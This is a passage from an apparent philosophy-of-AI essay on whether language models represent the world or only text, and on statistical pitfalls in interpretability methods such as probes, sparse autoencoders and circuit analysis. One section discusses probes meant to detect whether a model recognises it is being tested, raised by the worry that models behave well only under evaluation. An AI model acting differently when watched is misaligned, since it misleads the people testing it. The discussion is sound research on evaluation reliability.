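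Arithmetic is less clear than the other five tasks in one respect. To check that GPT-OSS combines numbers with positions, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without certain pairings and tested whether it could predict the missing ones. In the other tasks, the formula predicted them much better than it could have if the model stored every pairing separately. In arithmetic it did not, so GPT-OSS's code for "3 in the second place" might be unrelated to its code for "3 in the first place".

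McCoy and colleagues think that networks are only approximately symbolic. In one experiment, they trained a decoder to reconstruct a sentence from GPT-OSS's activations at the full stop. It got every word right 71 per cent of the time from the model's own activations, and 96 per cent from the formula's version of them. They infer that the model has the structure the formula describes, but with some noise. If cautious realism is right, we should expect this of a good but idealised explanation.

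However, this is a structure of symbols. The edit to "polite" changed which noun the adjective went with, and it would have worked just as well if nothing in the model stood for economists.

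## Do networks trained on text represent the world or only text?

Suppose researchers find a state that a language model uses when it answers questions about Warsaw. The state might represent the city, or only how people use the word "Warsaw", for instance that it often follows "the capital of Poland is". These two possibilities differ in when the state would be wrong. If Poland moved its capital and nobody had written about it yet, a state that represents Warsaw as the capital would be wrong, but a state that represents which word usually comes next would still be right.

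In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean. In their thought experiment, which Iwan Williams retells, two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it breaks the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself, with replies like those the other would have sent. But it has never come across a coconut and can't connect the signal for "coconut" with the thing. Bender and Koller think that if the islander sent instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus wouldn't understand them.

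*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* does not settle the octopus case but offers two replies. The first is that coconuts affect the octopus indirectly, by causing people to write about them. The second is that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. In support, the paper describes a 2024 experiment by Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers on sequences produced by a process with hidden states. The transformers saw only the sequences, but their activations came to track how probable each hidden state was.

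The causal chain from the world to text is only weak evidence that networks trained on text represent the world. Williams points out that people constantly write about things that are absent, fictional or false, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that there is a coconut nearby. The hidden-state experiment is better evidence, but it shows only that a network can track what produces its data, not that ordinary language models do this for coconuts or cities.

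### Colours, places and dates

Other replies to the octopus argument appeal to structure. In *CIELAB*, a three-dimensional colour space, the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) placed 18 common colour terms in this space, using samples that 51 people had named. They checked whether terms for similar colours produced similar activations in language models trained only on text.

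The score is 1 if the activations and the colour space always agree on which of two pairs of colours is more alike, and 0 if they agree half the time. The best layer of the BERT model scored 0.26 when the colour terms appeared in ordinary sentences. That means agreement about 63 per cent of the time, which is clearly better than chance but still a loose match.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract an actual map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They scored the probes on places left out of the probes' training:

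R² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. With the largest model, the probes scored 0.91 for places and 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died, but only 0.36 for sites within New York City.

Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a high probe score might be misleading. A model could have one direction for "in Poland", another for "in Kenya" and so on, but no information about where the countries are. A probe could still learn to output 52 degrees north for anything Polish and 0 degrees for anything Kenyan. Its outputs would form a good map even though the geography was in the probe rather than the model.

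To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country and then tested them on that country. For each place, they calculated the percentage of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random predictions would give 50 per cent. For the largest model, the figure was 7 per cent when the probe had trained on other places in the same country and 16 per cent when it had not. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself has learned some of the layout.

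They also found single units that track dates. When they fixed one of these units at different values, the smallest Llama-2 model changed its prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book appeared. So the model uses the unit, but the unit could still represent either a date or the digits that tend to follow certain titles.

### How much is already in the words?

Abdou and colleagues also tested fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. It does no further processing of the sentence, yet it scored 0.23 on colours, close to BERT's 0.26. Counting which words appear within three words of each colour term gave 0.17.

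Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the same kind of check on the map by replacing Llama-2's activations with fixed word vectors, averaged over the words in each place name. Probes on these averages scored between 0.50 and 0.59 for latitude and longitude, compared with about 0.88 for the smallest Llama-2 model. Some of the clues to location are easy to understand, since the vectors for eastern place names are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and the vectors for southern ones are closer to that for "dengue".

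Averaging can't distinguish two places with the same name, so Barenholtz also tried fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. These scored 0.79 for places, against nearly 0.9 for Llama-2, and 0.80 for years of death, against 0.82 for Llama-2. The comparison somewhat favors the article vectors, because they come with the right place or person already identified, while Llama-2 has to infer it from the name.

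Llama-2 was still much more precise. Half of its predictions fell within about 760 km of the right place, compared with 2,450 km for the article vectors. But this precision adds little to R². Guessing the average position for each place's country would score at least 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predicted latitudes and the true ones was only 0.35. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, the probes did worse on them than always guessing their average position, whichever vectors or activations the probes used.

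One of his results is more favourable to the map. He removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear probe could use to identify the country, then trained new probes on what remained. Within countries, their predictions correlated with the true latitudes at about 0.55. When he also removed what the fixed word vectors could predict, the correlation fell only to 0.46. So the model seems to have some finer geographic information that these simple word associations don't supply. Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack world models. He thinks their advantage over fixed word vectors could come from richer word associations or from something of a different kind.

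His experiments provide a simpler rival explanation, which the explanatory standard requires us to look for. We can no longer take a high score on places and dates as evidence of more than word associations. But this doesn't show that the model represents *only* word associations, because those associations carry information about the places.

Some researchers appeal instead to similarities between networks trained on different kinds of data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) answers the octopus argument by pointing to structure that text shares with images, sounds and neural signals. A related argument holds that networks grow more alike because they are all approaching the structure of one reality. Landau and Keren (2026) object in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that a match between two networks can't show what either represents. They also cite Gröger and colleagues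 (2026), who found that larger networks offer more opportunities for accidental matches. Many of the reported similarities disappeared after a correction for this, although some more local ones survived.

Even a perfect match between a network trained on text and one trained on pictures would not settle whether the first represents the world or only text. If the way people write about dogs mirrors the way dogs look, the two networks should resemble each other in either case.

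### Which correspondence explains success?

Williams thinks the central difficulty is that a model's activations may match the world only because they match the structure of text, which is what the model uses. To find out whether this is so, we have to ask which match explains the model's success.

We first need to know whether the model uses the relations between its states. Williams discusses a 2024 experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick that suggests it sometimes does. When a language model named the capital of Poland, some of its layers added a certain vector to the activations, which changed the model's intermediate prediction from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The experimenters added the same vector in other contexts, and it changed "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". The addition had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, but where it works, the model is using a consistent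 relation between its states. That relation might correspond to the one between countries and their capitals, or the one between two groups of words.

Williams then imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków. The news hasn't spread, so most people still write "Warsaw", and so does the model. The same answer, produced by the same activations, is a failure if the model's task is to name the capital but a success if its task is to predict the most likely next word. We therefore can't say which correspondence explains the model's success until we know what counts as success.

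Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, consider the network that plays Othello perhaps the most compelling evidence that text-trained networks could have a *world model*, in the minimal sense of a structural correspondence with part of the world that the network exploits. (They add that later studies found a "bag of heuristics" in it, meaning many local and sometimes conflicting rules.) But this network can't help us here, because the moves so far determine the position on the board. The position can't change while the moves stay the same, in the way that a capital can move while the text stays the same.

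Williams identifies a model's task using Shea's idea that successful outcomes are the ones that stabilised the behaviour. In the first stage of training, called *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in existing text, so on this view its task is to predict text. If most writers repeat a falsehood, the model learns to repeat it too.

Many chatbots are then trained further on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its scores guide changes to the model. If people prefer accurate answers, accuracy becomes part of why the model answers as it does. Williams concludes that such a model can have tasks that involve getting facts right. Millière and Buckner report a similar argument by Coelho Mollo and Millière, who infer that a language model needs neither senses nor a body to represent the world, as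 long as its training selects for representing it.

One problem with this is that the raters reward what they *believe* is accurate. If they hadn't heard about Kraków, they would approve of "Warsaw", and the training would reinforce that answer. In Shea's maze, we could ignore the dot on the floor because the rat would have found the food without it. By the same test, approval seems to matter here rather than truth, since approval of a false answer would have changed the model in the same way. So perhaps the model's task is only to please the raters.

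Williams can reply that a rat's learning also depends on signals in its brain, which an experimenter could trigger without any food. We don't infer that the rat's task was to produce those signals, because food normally causes them. Similarly, if raters check answers against an atlas, the facts normally cause their approval. The reply is weaker when raters judge answers by whether they sound right.

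### Three verdicts on Warsaw

Suppose the capital has moved, and a language model still answers "Warsaw". Philosophers could disagree about whether the state behind this answer is mistaken.

| View | Model trained only to predict text | Model also trained on human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Realist: content depends on what stabilised the behaviour | Accurate, unless the model predicts words by way of the facts | Mistaken, if a match with the facts explains its earlier good answers |
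| Realist: content is only about text | Accurate | Accurate |
| Deflationist: content depends partly on what we want to explain | Either | Either |

The first realist's verdicts are conditional because we can't tell how a model does a task just by knowing what the task is. Williams points out that a model trained only on text might use facts about the world as an intermediate step. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for instance, it could start from a country's true capital and then change it. So even if training rewarded only the prediction of text, we can't infer that the model represents only text. Millière and Buckner call a similar inference the "redescription fallacy".

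Some sceptics are close to the second view. According to Millière and Buckner, Titus (2024) argues that sensitivity to statistical properties explains the behaviour of language models better than sensitivity to meaning does. This is the simpler view of a model that has only been pretrained. If a chatbot sends a traveller to the wrong city, the view implies that the answer is false but that no state inside the model misrepresents anything. That is consistent, but it leaves out the possibility that feedback shaped the model by penalising false answers.

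A deflationist such as Egan could say that the state is accurate when we explain how well the model predicts text, and mistaken when we explain why the traveller got lost. Harding's method comes close to this in practice. As Williams notes, she stipulates the task instead of looking for one that doesn't depend on human interpretation.

The deflationist can also challenge the first realist's appeal to training history. The state that produces "Warsaw" probably formed during pretraining. Suppose the raters never saw a question about Poland, and the later training left this state and its effects unchanged. Whether the state still came to represent the city depends on how we describe the behaviour that feedback stabilised. It did if the behaviour was "answering factual questions", but perhaps not if it was "answering questions about France". The realist needs a reason to choose one description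 over the other, beyond its being more useful to us.

### Could an experiment decide?

Williams proposes an experiment to separate the first two views. In text, "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", so the pattern of words that occur together differs from the pattern that links countries to their capitals. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match one pattern more closely, then the other, and see which change improves the model's performance more. They should measure how well a model trained only on text predicts text, and how often a model trained on feedback gives true answers.

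Chen and colleagues came closest to this in 2023. They used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude in two language models, then pushed each city's activations towards or away from the values that fitted its true location. Pushing them away made the models much worse at identifying a city's country, and pushing them closer helped slightly. Williams argues that the truth of the models' answers was the wrong measure of success, because both models had learned only to predict text. Williams also points out that Chen and colleagues didn't compare this effect with the effect of changing how well the activations matched patterns in text.

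Williams's own proposal has a further difficulty. "Australia" may often appear near "Sydney", but the sentence "The capital of Australia is" presumably ends with "Canberra" most of the time. A model that has learned this longer pattern will do better with the true capitals even if it represents only text. So the experiment could rule out simple word associations, but not richer ones.

A harder test would use text that is mostly wrong. Researchers could train a network on documents about an invented country, most of which name the wrong capital, while scattered details about its parliament and embassies fit the right one. Suppose the network repeats the mistake when it imitates those writers but has a state that picks out the right city, and changing this state changes its answers about the parliament, the embassies and the president's home together. Someone could still say that the state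 represents a complicated pattern in the text, but it would be hard to describe that pattern without mentioning the city.

The deflationist could accept this result too, and it would leave her fewer contents to attribute to the network. She would still deny that the network's training determines which task we should judge it by, and we can't test that claim by changing the activations.

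## When does the same standard defeat an interpretability claim?

A finding about a network's activations is good evidence for a claim only if we would probably not have got that finding if the claim were false. A standard method of analysis in neuroscience failed this test in 2009, when Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to predict which situations were emotional.

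The mistake was to test each of the many small volumes in a brain scan separately without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 volumes contain only noise, and we accept any result that chance would produce at most 5 per cent of the time, about 50 will pass. The usual remedy is to make the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers who study neural networks need a similar safeguard. Its equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The remedy is to run the same analysis on the trained network and on many random copies of it, then calculate

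p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies)

If three of 100 random copies score at least as high as the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies can be enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, because p is 1/21, or about 0.048, if none of them scores that high.

The paper tries this on the language model BERT, with probes that tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes did far better than guessing in every layer, but never significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

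Another test used a small Pythia model and the place names from Gurnee and Tegmark's map experiment. This time the random copies kept the trained model's word vectors and randomized only the later layers. Probes on the word vectors alone predicted location with an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 for probes placed after the random layers. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than those on the random ones. So the model had learned something about where places are, but much less than its raw score suggests. This fits Barenholtz's results with fixed word vectors.

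The comparison with the salmon is a little misleading, though, because a random network does hold information about its input, while the salmon's brain held none about the photographs. The network turns the word "wonderful" into much the same numbers each time, and a probe can learn that those numbers go with good reviews. The probe's success isn't due to chance, so a stricter statistical threshold won't remove it. On this evidence, the claim that BERT represents sentiment fails the demand for no simpler rival explanation, because the probe may only be detecting words in the review. BERT may still represent sentiment, but we would need other evidence to show it.

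### Features in networks that have learned nothing

To train a probe, researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that looks for meaningful directions without being told what they are. It learns a large stock of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from just a few of them:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the activation vector, each d is a direction, and each z is the strength with which that direction is active. Nearly all the z's are zero for any given input. In the basic version, training minimises

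(distance between x and its reconstruction)² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

where λ is a penalty for activity. Suppose the stock contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). We can rebuild the activation (1.2, 1.6) exactly by using the first two directions at strengths 1.2 and 1.6, or by using the third at strength 2. The penalties are 2.8λ and 2λ, so training favours the third direction alone. Researchers hope that such a direction stands for one thing, such as legal terminology.

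There may be tens of thousands of directions, so researchers usually have a language model describe each one after reading passages that activate it strongly. They then test whether a language model can use the description to predict where else the direction is active.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of several sizes and on versions of the same models with random weights. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, automated descriptions of the autoencoders' features scored about as well for the random versions as for the trained one. The descriptions scored near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

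The examples suggest why. In the random networks, one direction was active on the word "small", another on "tasks" and another on "papers". It is easy to describe such a direction and predict where it will be active. But the presence of the word "papers" in the text explains the activity more simply than "the network has a feature for papers" does. The feature claim also fails the demand about success and error, because a random network doesn't use the word to do anything, so nothing would count as a mistake.

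Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each direction's activity was spread over different words. The spread increased from layer to layer in the trained models, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random ones. Because of this difference, which the standard scores didn't capture, they don't conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained networks.

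Even in a trained network, the autoencoder may find the wrong directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder they tested reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. But three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, mainly the most common ones. The fourth found 43 per cent, and it found nearly all of them when every direction was equally common. So autoencoders can find the true directions, but a good reconstruction doesn't show that they have.

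Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on a real language model, Gemma 2, while keeping part of each autoencoder random or nearly random. These did almost as well as ordinary autoencoders. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions predicted activity, 0.69 against 0.72 for how well single directions picked out particular concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for using the directions to make targeted edits to the model's answers.

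The result for edits is the most worrying, since interventions are supposed to be better evidence than descriptions. It means that quite different sets of directions can support equally good edits, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the directions are the network's own vehicles. However, directions can stay "close to random" and still reflect some learning. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which still allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to that starting point.

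### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Researchers sometimes start with an algorithm and ask whether a network carries it out. In *causal abstraction*, they look for a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Changing the activations must affect the network's answer in the same way that changing the corresponding variables affects the algorithm's answer.

Suppose a network receives two pairs of letters and should answer "yes" if the letters match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm checks each pair, then compares the results. For AABB, both pairs match, so the answer is "yes". For CDEE, only the right pair matches. We copy the part of the activations that supposedly records whether the left pair matches from the CDEE run into the AABB run. The algorithm would now have "no match" on the left and "match" on the right, so the network should answer "no".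 *Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps that give the answer the algorithm predicts.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this test is trivial if we allow any map at all, even though it looks like the content-matched intervention that the explanatory standard demands. Under the paper's assumptions, we can map any algorithm that does a task perfectly onto any network that does the same task. The most important assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, and that for each possible answer, every layer has some activations that would lead to it.

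This is possible, roughly, because a sufficiently complicated map can recover all four letters from the activations and compute whether the left pair matches. When we swap that value, the map can produce new activations that lead the rest of the network to the required answer, even if the network itself never compared the first two letters.

The proof guarantees only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues checked whether they could find one in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. Only the two larger Pythia models they examined had learned this task. But with a flexible map, they got 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy on models of every size with random weights, even though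 these models couldn't do the task.

Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem in 1988, when he argued that every ordinary physical object implements every simple computing device of a certain kind. Suppose a stone passes through physical states 1, 2, 3 and 4 as it warms in the sun. If we label states 1 and 3 "on" and states 2 and 4 "off", the stone seems to implement a device that switches on and off. This is as easy as Newman's way of finding a given structure in any collection of things.

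The usual reply to Putnam is that implementing a device also depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. A real switch would have stayed off if nobody had pressed it, but our labels for the stone don't specify what it would have done. Sutter and colleagues show that this reply isn't quite enough. Their maps do more than relabel a single history, because they correctly predict what happens when researchers intervene. But the maps are so flexible that they, rather than the network, can contain the algorithm.

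The explanatory standard still gives us two reasons to reject such a map. First, the map doesn't meet the demand about success and error, because a network that can't do the task has no successes for the algorithm to explain. Second, it doesn't unify the cases. An algorithm that depends only on the order of the names should work for any names, but when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, its accuracy was low.

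### Restricting the map

An obvious response is to allow only simple maps. Most researchers already use linear maps, which pick out directions or flat subspaces. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues studied, flexible maps fitted almost perfectly throughout training, but the fit of linear maps improved roughly as the model learned the task. This suggests that linear maps detect something the model has learned. But Sutter and colleagues, who share this intuition, say they can't justify it formally, and the linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself.

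Linear maps can also find structure that isn't there. Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, point to earlier experiments in which linear maps had substantial effects even in untrained models. Linear maps also miss anything a network represents nonlinearly, and making them more flexible to catch such cases brings back the original problem.

Rozner and Shain briefly train a language model on one altered sentence and see which other sentences the change affects, a method that needs no map. For example, they train it to predict "glam" instead of "duck" in "A duck quacks". If the model represents the bird separately from the food, the probability of "glam" should rise more in other sentences about live ducks than in sentences about roast duck.

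In one experiment, researchers removed the ending "-er" from words like "teacher" and words like "taller". They measured whether the effects spread mainly among words of the same kind, on a scale where chance is 0.5. RoBERTa-large scored 0.89 after training and 0.52 with random weights. Across all five models, the trained versions scored 0.74 to 0.89 and the untrained ones 0.51 to 0.54.

This is good evidence of unification, since training on one sentence affects others that share an abstract property. The method also passes the dead-salmon test, because it doesn't find this pattern in untrained models. But it doesn't locate the state that represents the difference between "teacher" and "taller".

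### Two circuits for one behaviour

A *circuit* is a part of a network that can produce some behaviour with the rest switched off. A circuit that seems to explain a behaviour may be one of several that do. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

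*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network with one input, which is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If we switch off either unit, the other still produces the right output, so "A alone" and "B alone" both pass the usual test for a circuit.

| | Input 1 | Input 0 | Input 0, with A set to 1 | Input 0, with B set to 1 |
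|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the network does | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction of "A alone" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction of "B alone" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction of "A and B" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The explanations fit the first two columns equally well. When we set the units separately, only "A and B" predicts every result correctly. The claim that A is *the* mechanism therefore fails the demand for content-matched intervention, although it passed a weaker test.

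Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing among explanations by virtues such as simplicity, which is often sensible but would mislead us here. "A alone" and "B alone" are both simpler than the correct explanation, and because the two units are exactly alike, no virtue could favour one over the other. We should prefer the simpler explanation only if it also predicts the effects of interventions equally well. But in a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will reveal a second pathway.

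### A probe that changes with the prompt

People who test AI models for safety worry that a model may behave well only because it recognises the test. Some researchers have looked for a direction in the activations that represents being tested. They compute the difference between the average activations for prompts that announce a test and those for prompts that suggest ordinary use. Then they score each model by how well this direction separates new test texts from ordinary requests.

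Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, points out that there are many ways to tell a model it is being tested, and that this method does not determine which to use. He wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and put the same task text inside each. Pairing each test wording with each ordinary-use wording gave 36 directions for each model.

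He then tested whether larger models had higher scores, using four models in the Qwen2.5 family. With one pair of wordings, the correlation between score and size was +0.94. By changing only the wording for ordinary use, he could get −0.02 or −0.82. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Two published papers had disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with size, and he could reproduce either result by choosing the wording.

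The directions also varied with the wording used to produce them. Two directions from the same wordings but different task texts were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings had an average cosine of only 0.37. A state that represents being tested should be much the same however the model learns that it is being tested, so the claim that any one of these directions represents being tested fails the demand for unification.

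A simpler explanation is that the direction may track differences in wording. The test texts were mostly artificial multiple-choice questions, while the ordinary ones were real requests from users. A classifier that used only word counts could separate them almost perfectly, scoring 0.993 out of 1. Noël also randomly swapped which prompt in each pair counted as the test in one published version of the method. This should make the resulting directions meaningless, but they still reached between 70 and 116 per cent of the published scores.

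Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the variation in scores. Noël used a standard formula to estimate how reliably the method compares models:

reliability = M / (M + W/k + T/n + E/kn)

M is the variation due to the models themselves. W is the variation due to differences in how models respond to changes in wording, and T is the corresponding variation for texts. E is the remaining variation, k is the number of wordings, and n is the number of sets of texts. With one wording and one set of texts, the reliability was 0.018, where 1 would be perfect. Adding sets of texts without limit would raise it only to 0.021, because W would stay as large. Using more wordings would help much more. Noël estimates that a fair comparison needs about nine wordings, assuming fairly large differences between the models.

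These estimates depend mainly on four models, and the exact figures differed in two other model families. They also don't show that models lack a representation of being tested. All the wordings shared about a quarter of the variation in the directions, and that shared part might be a better candidate for such a representation than any single direction. One published result, a rise in scores with size across 15 models, also held after the only correction Noël could apply.

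### When safety depends on the claim

Suppose a company uses a probe like this to decide whether to trust its safety tests. Depending on the wording, it might conclude that its larger models are more or less likely to notice a test, and either conclusion could affect whether it releases a model. Barez and colleagues warn that a partial or mistaken understanding of a model's mechanisms can create false confidence, and that safety guarantees based on that understanding may fail unexpectedly.

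Claims about control can also go beyond the evidence. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses how language models refuse harmful requests. If changing a layer's activations makes a model refuse more often, those activations affect refusal on the prompts tested. But this doesn't show that the researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the change will work against new ways of tricking the model.

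If the network with two copies of its input produced a harmful action, engineers who found the circuit "A alone" might disable A and announce that they had removed the mechanism. B would still produce the action. The engineers would notice this if they retested the network on the same inputs, but in a large model, the second pathway might matter only in situations that nobody tested.

An engineer who only needs a safety tool to work can use a probe that responds to certain words and represents nothing about danger, as long as dangerous answers keep containing those words. To rely on the probe when the wording changes, we need to know what it responds to, so the demands for unification and for no simpler rival matter in practice too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that judging usefulness requires a proper comparison, since a tool may do no better than the same tool built on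 a random network.

### Does a realist need a single explanation?

Several explanations of a network can be true together, so results like those of Méloux and colleagues do not refute the realist view that there is a fact about what a state represents. "A carries the input to the output" and "B carries the input to the output" are both true of the network with two copies, though adding "alone" to either would make it false.

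Joshi and colleagues argue that the evidence usually supports a whole class of explanations, and that we can be confident only of what those explanations have in common. They give the example of two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but they already differ before anyone tests them with a magnet. Similarly, two explanations of a network may be equally good now only because researchers haven't yet tried the experiment that would separate them.

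So a realist can believe that there is a fact about content without having a unique explanation, but she needs evidence that favours one explanation before she claims to know which fact it is. Her position would be much harder to defend if two incompatible claims about content would remain equally good after every possible experiment, and the system's history didn't decide between them either. The experiments on circuits and probes don't show that this is the case.

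A deflationist can more easily accept several explanations, at least when they differ only in content. Egan could say that a direction represents *a test* when we study how models behave under evaluation, and *a multiple-choice question* when we study how they process formats. But she couldn't use this freedom to defend a bad probe, because the two descriptions predict different activations for a test without multiple-choice questions, and which prediction is correct is a causal fact.

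Flexible maps are a more serious problem for Egan. Her theory proper has to specify which algorithm a system uses. If we can fit any suitable algorithm to any network, the claim that a network uses a particular one is empty. She therefore has to restrict the maps, for a reason beyond our taste for simple descriptions. She could require the map to group activations only when they have similar effects on the rest of the network, as she does with the voltages in her adder. That would probably exclude the maps that Sutter and colleagues fitted to random networks. It would also make the choice of algorithm depend on the network's causal organisation, which she has always said provides the explanation.
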